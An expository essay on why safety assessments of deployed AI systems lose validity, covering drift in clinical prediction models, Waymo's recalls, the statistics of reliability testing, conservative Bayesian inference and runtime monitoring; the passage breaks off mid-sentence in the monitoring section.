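Label shift changes the share of alarms that are correct, even though the error rate for each kind of case stays the same. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan, a threshold that flagged 60% of the visits with sepsis also flagged 17% of the visits without it. Sepsis occurred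 in 4.1% of visits, so only 13% of the flags were correct. If sepsis became as rare there as at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where it occurred in 1.8% of visits, and nothing else changed, only 6% of the flags would be correct. Nurses would reasonably conclude that the tool had got worse, although it would score each patient exactly as before.

Reweighting the old data cannot repair concept shift, because some of the old answers are now wrong and the team needs new ones. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of new treatment guidelines, which change the relation between a patient's data and the outcome. It classes laboratory values that shift with new instruments as a change in the inputs alone, which seems too simple. If a new analyser reads 10% higher for the same blood, a given reading now comes from a different sort of patient than before,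 so P(y | x) has changed too. Real shifts often change both the inputs and P(y | x).

### Four clinical models over two years

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on unchanged models. It followed four models in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models, their thresholds or their intended use. Hospital staff used all four in routine care, and each produced between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

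The study's two main measures were AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means that the predicted risks differ too much between patients.

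| System | AUROC at validation | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope at validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: risk from CT and MR scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

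In the first six months, systems A and B lost little of their ability to rank patients, but their calibration slope fell by 0.13. By the later period, when system A gave one patient ten times the odds of another, the true ratio was only about five. Ward staff act when a score crosses a fixed threshold, so a threshold chosen for the old scale now selects the wrong number of patients. System D lost more of its ranking ability than the others but less of its calibration, while system C lost almost no ranking ability.

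Changes in the patients explained little of the decline. Kopanitsa compared measures of the population, such as age, case mix and how common the outcome was, with measures of the data supply, such as missing inputs and delays. The data supply accounted for an extra 21 to 28 percentage points of the variation in calibration, depending on which system the analysis left out, and the population for 5 to 7. In systems A and B, recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not yet completed went missing more often. A model can therefore degrade when a ward starts entering blood pressures an hour later, even if the patients have not changed.

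These are associations from one organisation and four anonymous systems, so the ranking of causes could differ elsewhere. The study also excluded retrained or adjusted models, so it describes what happens without maintenance. A hospital that maintains its models should do better.

Some of the early loss may not be an effect of time. The average slope fell by 0.08 in the first three months, most likely because live data are messier than the validation data. The same doubt applies to the model in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*. In 152 later patients, the model still ranked well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its slope was only 0.58, although neither its inputs nor the outcome rate had changed significantly. A slope that low is a common sign of overfitting, in which a model reproduces quirks of its training data, and overfitting would have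 been present from the first day. It is a poor explanation for the decline in Kopanitsa's four systems, whose slopes were close to 1 at validation and kept falling after the sixth month.

### Changes in use

A model can also face new conditions because someone uses it in a new setting. The Barthel index is a standard score of how well a person manages daily activities such as eating and dressing. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* tested models that estimate this score on a large group of nursing-home residents, without retraining the models. For one set of models, the AUROC for current abilities fell from 0.795 in the original population to 0.693. For a second set, used to re-evaluate people, it fell only from 0.947 to 0.940 for current abilities, but from 0.876 to 0.738 for abilities three months ahead. One successful transfer is therefore weak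 evidence that the next will succeed, even within the same tool.

Model settings also transfer poorly between sites. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each site had first tuned the model to its own past patients. Michigan would have missed many more cases than it intended if it had used Emory's threshold.

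In November 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, extended its public rides to freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Fox News. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of them (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

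Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. A recall doesn't always take a product off the road, and this one consisted of new software and some operational changes. Waymo resumed freeway driving from 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to Waymo. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide.

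Roadworks are common on freeways, so part of the fault lies in how Waymo prepared for the new roads. But the case also shows the limits of a long record in one setting, since years of driving on city streets could not have revealed how the system would treat a closed freeway ramp.

The way people use a system can change, as well as where they use it. Suppose doctors at first catch 80% of a diagnostic tool's errors, but a few years of good experience lead them to check less carefully and catch only 40%. The share of errors that reaches patients rises from 20% to 60%, and testing the tool alone would not detect the increase. This effect is plausible, but direct measurements of it over time are hard to find.

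The closest field data concern problems with use in general. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) linked 903 FDA-authorised devices to reports of problems in the United States and safety notices from 18 European countries. For 31 devices, there were reports that people had not used them as the maker expected. Makers recalled 12 of these (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (under 4%). After adjustment for other factors, the recall rate was about three times as high for devices with reported usage problems, but the uncertainty was wide, from just under 1 to almost 11 times. Makers also use safety notices to announce corrections, so a notice and a recall may sometimes record the same event. The data support the view that use is a weak point in these products, but they cannot show that use had drifted since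 approval.

### Outputs that alter later data

When a model predicts that a patient on a hospital ward will deteriorate, staff act to prevent it, which changes the outcomes that engineers later use to judge the model. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would have needed intensive care. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent 30 of those cases. The records now show 20 correct warnings out of 100, instead of the 50 they would have shown without early treatment. The model appears to have become less accurate because staff used its warnings successfully.

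This apparent decay can become real. If the maker retrains the model on the new records, in which most patients with those alarming values did well, the new model will give similar patients lower scores. Staff will then stop giving them early treatment.

Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if a doctor ordered a culture of a body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient with failing organs, the patient can be recorded as having sepsis and the alert counted as correct. Sepsis rates at all four sites stayed in line with past rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that it had no large effect of this kind. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because every site was already sending alerts from the old version, which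 may have raised the past rates too.

In other cases, using the system removes the evidence needed to check it. When a radiologist and an AI tool both read a chest X-ray, a hospital can audit the tool by comparing the two readings. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that the hospital loses this comparison once the tool reports normal X-rays on its own, unless radiologists keep reading a random sample of them.

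The example vehicle could create such a loop by changing how pedestrians behave. If people learn that the cars always stop, they may step into the road more readily. Even if the detector performed exactly as it did in the tests, the extra encounters would raise the expected number of collisions, just as moving the vehicle to streets around schools would.

It is uncertain how much decay is caused by feedback in practice. Kopanitsa mentions such loops in reviewing earlier work, but the closest measurement was how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts in systems A and B, which had little or no association with calibration. The mechanism is logically sound and is a good reason to distrust outcome data from a ward where staff follow the model's advice, but the evidence doesn't support quoting a typical size for the effect.

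### Hazards that nobody had listed

An assessment can also become invalid while the system, its users and its surroundings all stay the same. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, use the term "ontological uncertainty" for cases where assessors are unaware that they lack some relevant knowledge. The car standard ISO 21448 deals with this through "triggering conditions", which are situations that expose a weakness in the system. Developers search for unknown ones, change the design or restrict where the vehicle may drive, and then argue that few remain. According to Burton and McDermid, the standard does not explain how to set a numerical limit for "few". They expect that some will always remain in complex systems, especially conditions that arise from combinations of circumstances.

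Flooded roads were such a condition for Waymo. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed down, but it drove in because it had no rule requiring it to stop for such water on a fast road. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that floodwater from a creek in San Antonio swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with systems produced from March 2022 onwards, which suggests that the rule had been missing for about four years.

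On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the operational domain and began keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This made the previous assessment valid again for a smaller set of conditions, but it also reduced the service.

A recall in November 2026 illustrates the point about combinations even better. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions at a junction and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Testers might well have covered hand signals and blocked views separately, but not a hand signal followed by a blocked view.

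The discovery of new hazards depends more on how far a fleet drives than on how much time passes. When NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025, it noted that the system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. At that rate, a situation that occurs once in ten million miles would come up about every five weeks. A test fleet driving 20,000 miles a week would encounter it about once every nine and a half years. The operator of a growing fleet should therefore expect new hazards to keep appearing, even if the roads don't change.

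Public expectations can also change, which Burton and McDermid list among the reasons a safety argument may stop being valid. If the city lowered its criterion from 0.25 collisions a year to 0.1, the example fleet, with its expected 0.2 collisions a year, would immediately fail to meet it.

### Faults that were there from the start

A failure after release may result from a careless first assessment rather than from the passage of time, and the two causes can be hard to separate. Waymo's school-bus recall is an example. Drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down and then drove on too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to a software update, although it looks like a failure to foresee a road situation. The system had long included a feature that moved a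 car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the movements of other road users, and afterwards it sometimes wrongly classed the car as blocking the bus.

Waymo replaced the software between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles, but incidents continued. NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, is examining one in Austin from 12 January 2026, and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known incidents came after the fix. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Either the fix was incomplete or the cars had an older weakness that the earlier update made worse.

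Each recall shows that a specific belief about the system's behaviour was wrong. The recalls do not show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and Rivers cites Waymo's own figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database in November 2024. The study found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices. Of these events, 43% came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices that reached the market by the same route.

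The risk of a first recall fell as devices got older, as it would if most recalls came from faults present at release rather than from ageing. Lee and colleagues estimated that 96.6% of devices had no recall after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. These figures imply that 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Devices with no reported clinical validation also had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Nearly all the devices had entered the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which does not require prospective tests on people.

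Recall data are good evidence about sudden, visible failures but poor evidence about slow decay, because a recall happens only when somebody notices a problem. A gradual loss of calibration like that in systems A and B might never cause one. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, which is how a maker would probably correct a drifting model. Many recalls also have little to do with the model. Makers attributed 27 of the 182 recalls to physical or biochemical hazards. In the data of Ren and colleagues, which cover largely the same products, 29 of the 43 recalled devices combined software with hardware. The recall rate was 12% for such devices and 2% for software alone.

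The Epic Sepsis Model's well-known failure in use probably had little to do with its age. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later tests by outside researchers, the most prominent in 2021, found AUROCs between 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.83. Wong and colleagues give three likely reasons. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it partly detected what doctors already suspected. Its developers compared it with outcome labels that were not clinical, and it did not generalise well to other hospitals. All three problems date from the model's development, and a proper test at each hospital before use could have exposed them.

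Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits between 2023 and 2025. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The old version's range is no worse than in the earlier tests, so there is little sign that it had deteriorated further, though the hospitals were different. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, despite having evidence that their original assessment was wrong.

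Some models stay stable for years. Vela and colleagues reported in 2022 that most of the models they tested got worse over time after training, but *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* found much less decay in Hong Kong's public hospitals. Researchers trained a separate model on each year's patients from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. For predicting death, the 2017 model had an AUROC of 0.878 and the 2008 model had 0.852. The 2013 model did best, at 0.881, so newer data did not always help.

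The Hong Kong result is reassuring about ranking, but in systems A and B, AUROC held up longest while calibration was already failing. The study also used past records, and no staff acted on the predictions, so late data entry and feedback had less chance to cause problems than they would in a working hospital.

With such variation, age alone is a poor basis for deciding when an assessment expires. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse after a set time unless the maker supplies confirming data. A short time limit would have caught many of the weak devices in their sample, because so many recalls came in the first year. An annual retest of ranking would usually find little for a model like those in Hong Kong. The assessment of the pedestrian detector with a limit of 0.5% expires when night driving passes 21%, which could happen in the detector's first winter.

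## Could enough testing before release settle the matter?

Extensive testing before release can leave little doubt about common failures, but testing for rare ones, including most fatal ones, would take so long that the software would change before the testing finished.

### How long a convincing test takes

Suppose a system fails at an average rate of r per mile and failures occur independently. The chance that it drives n miles without failing is

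(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

An engineer who wants to show that the rate is below r chooses n so large that a system at or above that rate would be unlikely to get through. If C is the confidence level, the chance of getting through should be at most 1 − C. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the system must travel without failure for about three times the average distance between failures of a system at the limit.

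The pedestrian detector is allowed to miss at most one encounter in 10,000. Showing that it meets this limit would take about 30,000 encounters without a miss, or 15 years for ten test cars with 200 encounters a year each. The criterion for the whole vehicle is harder to test because it allows only 0.25 collisions a year from missed detections across 1,000 vehicles. The entire fleet would have to drive for 12 years without such a collision. The team could test the parts separately, with 30,000 encounters for the detector and about 300 staged misses for the emergency brake, but multiplying the two results would ignore causes that can make both fail, such as heavy rain.

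Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the formula to road deaths for RAND, an American research organisation. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives

n = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years without a fatal crash. Far less driving would be needed for less severe outcomes, with 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

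These are the most favourable cases. If the engineers plan from the outset to tolerate one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to show that a system is safer than human drivers if it causes 20% fewer deaths. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at 95% confidence requires 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the same hundred cars. The distance falls quickly as the improvement grows.

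Safety engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system is about one in a billion flight hours. Testing a system against that limit would take about three billion failure-free hours, or over 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing alone cannot support claims of such low failure rates. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion that year and examined two alternatives. The first, extrapolating from the falling rate at which testers find bugs, turned out to need just as much testing. The second was to run several separately written programs and compare their answers. This helps only to the extent that the programs fail independently, which no feasible experiment can confirm at such low failure rates.

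*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding safety functions, while another part of the same standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Testing can support more modest targets. At Sizewell B, which had a hard-wired backup, the software was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. About 3,000 failure-free demands would support that figure at 95% confidence.

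### The software changes before the test ends

The formula assumes one fixed system and one fixed mix of conditions. A fleet that drives 12 million miles between software releases would need about 23 releases to collect 275 million miles, so a proof about the first release would arrive when the fleet was finishing its twenty-third. If no one dies in the 12 million miles driven on a single release, we can conclude only that its death rate is below 25 per 100 million miles, a limit about 23 times the human rate.

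The maker could freeze the software until the test was complete, but then the cars would keep every fault that engineers found during the test. ISO 21448 uses the same formula to decide when a road test may stop. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), if the car shows severe enough hazardous behaviour before that point, the engineers must modify the system and start a new test. They cannot extend the old one, because repeated chances make a bad system more likely to pass.

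When Kalra and Paddock wrote, distance was the obvious obstacle. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Waymo had reached 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At that pace, the fleet covers 12 million miles in about three weeks and 275 million in about 16 months. The remaining obstacle is that both the software and the streets would have to stay the same for those 16 months.

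### What prior confidence adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how their colleagues built it and what the reviews found. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results. It starts from a prior distribution, which gives a weight to every possible failure probability p. After n failure-free tests, it multiplies each weight by (1 − p)ⁿ, so high values of p lose most of their weight.

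Nobody can justify a complete prior distribution for a complex program. In conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London have done much to develop, the assessor supplies only one or two statements about the prior, then uses whichever distribution fits them and gives the worst answer.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system is free of faults, and so will never fail. About the other 10% the assessor claims nothing. If the system does have faults, let it fail with probability q in each mile. After n failure-free miles, the chance that it will survive another m is

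[0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ]

The next step is to find the q that makes this chance smallest. A large q would probably have caused a failure already, and a tiny q is unlikely to cause one in the next m miles, so the worst value lies in between. The chance of surviving another n miles is at least 97%, and the chance of surviving another 10n miles is at least 93%. An assessor who instead treats all failure probabilities as equally likely would get about 50% and 9%.

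John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, considers this the best explanation of how assurance works. Each failure-free period justifies another about ten times as long, so an aircraft type can progress from test flights to the lifetime of its fleet. He argues that without prior confidence, failure-free miles give only weak confidence that the system will cover the same distance again without failing.

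The guarantee was already 90% before the first mile and rose only to 93%, so most of it comes from the assessor's initial statement. Nobody can reasonably say that a pedestrian detector is free of faults, since its test results show that it misses people.

A weaker statement is more realistic. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, describe a version of the method that needs only a confidence bound. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the detector's miss probability is at most y, where y is one in 10,000. The worst prior puts the whole 90% exactly at y and the other 10% at a single higher value, z. The expected miss probability after n encounters without a miss is then at most

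[0.9y(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.9(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − z)ⁿ]

with z chosen to make the result as large as possible. Before any tests the bound is about 10%, because the detector might be useless. After 100 encounters it is 4.9 in 10,000, and after 1,000 it is 1.4. However long the test continues, the bound never falls below one in 10,000. Testing quickly rules out a hopeless detector, but it cannot show that the detector is better than the assessor was prepared to claim at the start.

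So the method depends on a good source for the initial 90%. For conventional code, that source might be mathematical analysis of the program or a strict development process. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, argue that engineers understand too little about how learned components work to use such sources. Engineers must instead test these components from the outside, which gives very low confidence, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a simpler, well-assured guard. The emergency brake in the example vehicle is such a guard.

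Researchers have relaxed some of the method's other assumptions. Fifty encounters on one rainy evening, for example, are not fifty independent tests, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops conservative bounds that allow for this. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future. These results make the calculation sounder, but the assessor still has to supply the prior confidence.

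### When a new version replaces the old one

A maker with 22 earlier releases has a great deal of driving that it would like to count in favour of the newest. Littlewood and colleagues worked out when this is legitimate. They let c be the assessor's confidence that the new version fails no more often than the old one. If the old version is known to fail with probability p, the worst-case expected failure probability of the new one is

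1 − c(1 − p)

With p at 0.1% and c at 90%, the result is about 10%, a hundred times worse than the old version. This is because there is a 10% chance that the new version is worse, and nothing in the assessor's beliefs limits how much worse.

Tests of the new version bring the figure down quickly. In the table, the assessor is 90% confident that the new version is no worse and 99% confident that the old one fails in at most 0.1% of demands. In the last column, the assessor is also 50% confident that the old version is free of faults.

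| Failure-free tests of the new version | Worst-case expected failure probability | With 50% confidence that the old version is fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.036% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.0037% |

In the middle column, the figure doesn't fall below 0.1%, because the new version may be only as good as the old one, and the old one may be no better than its bound. An assessor can get a lower figure by giving some weight to the possibility that the old version was much better than its bound, or even perfect. A claim of perfection isn't credible for a trained model, so the assessor would need a detailed, well-supported account of the old version's failure rate.

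Using the old version's distribution of failure probability as the prior for the new version is not cautious, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. In one of the paper's examples, the old version fails in about 0.1% of demands on average. After 100,000 failure-free tests of the new version, this prior gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, while the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is 26 in a million. This is because the new version may be only slightly better than a bad old one. It would then be more likely to pass the tests than the old version would have been, so passing them is weaker evidence against a mediocre failure probability than this prior implies.

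The assessor can count old evidence only after establishing the old version's reliability well and finding a defensible value for c. Both versions must also do the same job in the same conditions, and the tests of the new version must represent those conditions. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had stated c as a number. They suggest that a value could be supported by records of earlier bug fixes, or by the fact that engineers only added a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system. Both kinds of support suit hand-written code better than a retrained network. The update that preceded Waymo's school-bus recall is a reason not to set c too high. Because c refers only to the overall failure rate, a new version can fail less often overall and still miss more wheelchair users.

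Doubt about safety accumulates over many releases. If each of 22 updates independently has a 95% chance of not making the software less safe, the chance that none of them did is 0.95²², or about 32%. A later improvement may cancel an earlier setback, but the assessor would have to show that it did.

The same mathematics applies when a system moves from one environment to another, where c is the confidence that the new environment is no harder than the old. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a navigation unit that engineers carried over from the Ariane 4 rocket to Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that conditions on the new rocket would be no harder.

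### Testing hazardous situations and simulating them

Engineers learn little from most miles of ordinary driving, so they can concentrate on the situations where failures are likely. Suppose all the detector's misses occur with people in dark clothing on wet streets at night, and such encounters make up 1% of the total. An overall limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters then allows one miss in 100 of these. The engineers need about 300 such encounters instead of 30,000 of every type.

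This very large saving depends on two assumptions. If the share of such encounters rises to 4%, the same tests support only a limit of four in 10,000. The team can recalculate for that change, but it is worse off if the detector also misses people in situations nobody thought to test. Rushby mentions a set of scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while the other half required 5,287. A team could therefore test the 26 thoroughly and still have no evidence about half the accidents.

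Simulation makes it practical to test thousands of scenarios and repeat them for every release, so it deals with software changes better than road tests can. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own system in place of a driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they provide no evidence about mistakes that software might make and people seldom do.

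A simulator can also be wrong about how a wet coat looks to a camera, so a detector can pass a simulated test and still miss a person wearing one on a real street. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and scenario testing, but they expected uncertainty to remain and suggested pilot projects and regulation that adapts as evidence arrives. That seems right, because simulation and scenario tests give good reasons to start a limited service but leave some questions that can be answered only by running it.

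### What the large fleets have shown

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet gathers evidence about them sooner. The following figures cover Waymo's 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The expected numbers come from human crash rates in the same areas, which Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
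|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |

Waymo shows its intervals only as bars on a chart, so those in the table are calculated from the crash counts that its percentages imply. The calculation assumes the human rates are exact, so the intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. For reported injuries, the human rate includes an uncertain correction for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

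The human comparison covers surface streets but not freeways. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The fleet has driven almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example, but that distance would be enough only for a system that didn't change and had no deaths.

An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), supports the general picture. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers. Waymo's rate of crashes of the kind that people would report to the police was 68% lower. That estimate rests on 64 Waymo crashes, and the interval that allows for chance alone runs from roughly 59% to 75%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*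 gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The average could therefore greatly overstate the reduction an operator would see in a new city.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a study that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving the latest cars. The second comparison is useful because newer vehicles might account for some of the advantage over drivers in general.

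Many driverless cars are empty when they crash, so there is nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied reports from all American operators of automated vehicles and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries. This is a good answer for the overall crash rate, but empty cars still affect the injury figures.

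Frequent outcomes are also an imperfect guide to rare ones. The human figures in the table contain one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. The estimate was too high here, but it could be too low for another system. Jang found that driverless cars differ from human drivers in the mix of crashes as well as the number. For example, the share of crashes involving no other vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers.

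Outsiders can calculate such rates only for Waymo. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that no other operator's mileage was available, and that the IIHS researchers consider the American data too poor for continuous monitoring as fleets expand.

Waymo's figures pool all its driverless miles to date, across every software and hardware release. The company defends this by arguing that studies of automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers, and that splitting the data into smaller groups would make the results less certain. It approves each new release through a separate safety framework and safety case, then uses the crash record to check that process. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but it is a poor way to judge the software now on the road.

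The reduction in injury crashes was 82% in the March 2026 figures from Waymo (2026) and was still 82% in the June figures, although the flooding and freeway incidents behind two of its recalls happened in between. Even a release that did hurt more people could go unnoticed. At Waymo's average rate, there are about eight injury crashes every 12 million miles. A release with twice that rate would add eight more over the same distance, and the pooled reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

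If the maker counted this release separately, it would see 16 injury crashes instead of the eight it expected. If it investigated every release with 14 or more, it would catch one this bad about 73% of the time and investigate a normal release about 3% of the time. The count could also show that the release was still safer than human drivers, who would have about 45 injury crashes over the same distance. It could not show this for serious injuries, because human drivers would have only 2.5 serious-injury crashes in 12 million miles, and a release just as dangerous would have none about 8% of the time.

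## How can monitoring show that an assessment no longer holds?

Counting injury crashes after each release can expose a bad release, but only after people have been hurt. For earlier warning, engineers add a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that watches the system in use and raises an alarm or starts a fallback. What a monitor can detect depends on the information it receives. Every monitor receives the model's inputs, and some also receive information about the circumstances, such as the weather. A few eventually receive the ground truth, the correct answer for each input. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that in medicine the ground truth is often late, expensive or unavailable.

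### Watching the inputs

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. Engineers choose a score that tends to be higher for unfamiliar inputs, such as the distance to the nearest training examples. They measure the score on ordinary inputs and fix the false alarm rate by setting a threshold that, say, only 1% of these inputs exceed. The detection rate then depends on how much the scores of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

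A monitor's readings for normal and unfamiliar inputs can overlap a great deal. *TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor built into the hardware of small AI devices. It raised false alarms on 1.03% of normal inputs while flagging only 13.6% of unfamiliar inputs, which were photographs of house numbers. One of its measurements caught 82.4% of images with altered contrast, but the monitor did not reliably detect noise, blur or compression.

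Such a monitor is no use for judging a single image. In a car that processes ten images a second, it would raise 360 false alarms an hour and still miss most of the unfamiliar images. It is much more reliable when its results are combined over many inputs. If it raised an alarm only after flagging at least six of the last 100 inputs, then at the rates above it would do so for more than 99% of unfamiliar batches and fewer than one in 1,000 normal ones. This calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, which successive video frames are not, so a car would have to draw its 100 images from different streets and times. The alarm could then show the operator that the fleet had entered unfamiliar conditions, but it would not warn a car that a particular image, such as one of a person in front of it, was unfamiliar.

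SafeML, which Koorosh Aslansefat and others introduced in 2020, compares groups of inputs directly. *Keep your Distance* (2022) sets out the procedure. Engineers start with trusted training data. In operation, the monitor collects live inputs in a buffer. For each feature, such as brightness, it computes an empirical cumulative distribution function F for the training data and another for the buffer, where F(v) is the share of values no greater than v. It then measures the gap between the two. One common measure is the Wasserstein distance, which for a single feature is the area between the curves:

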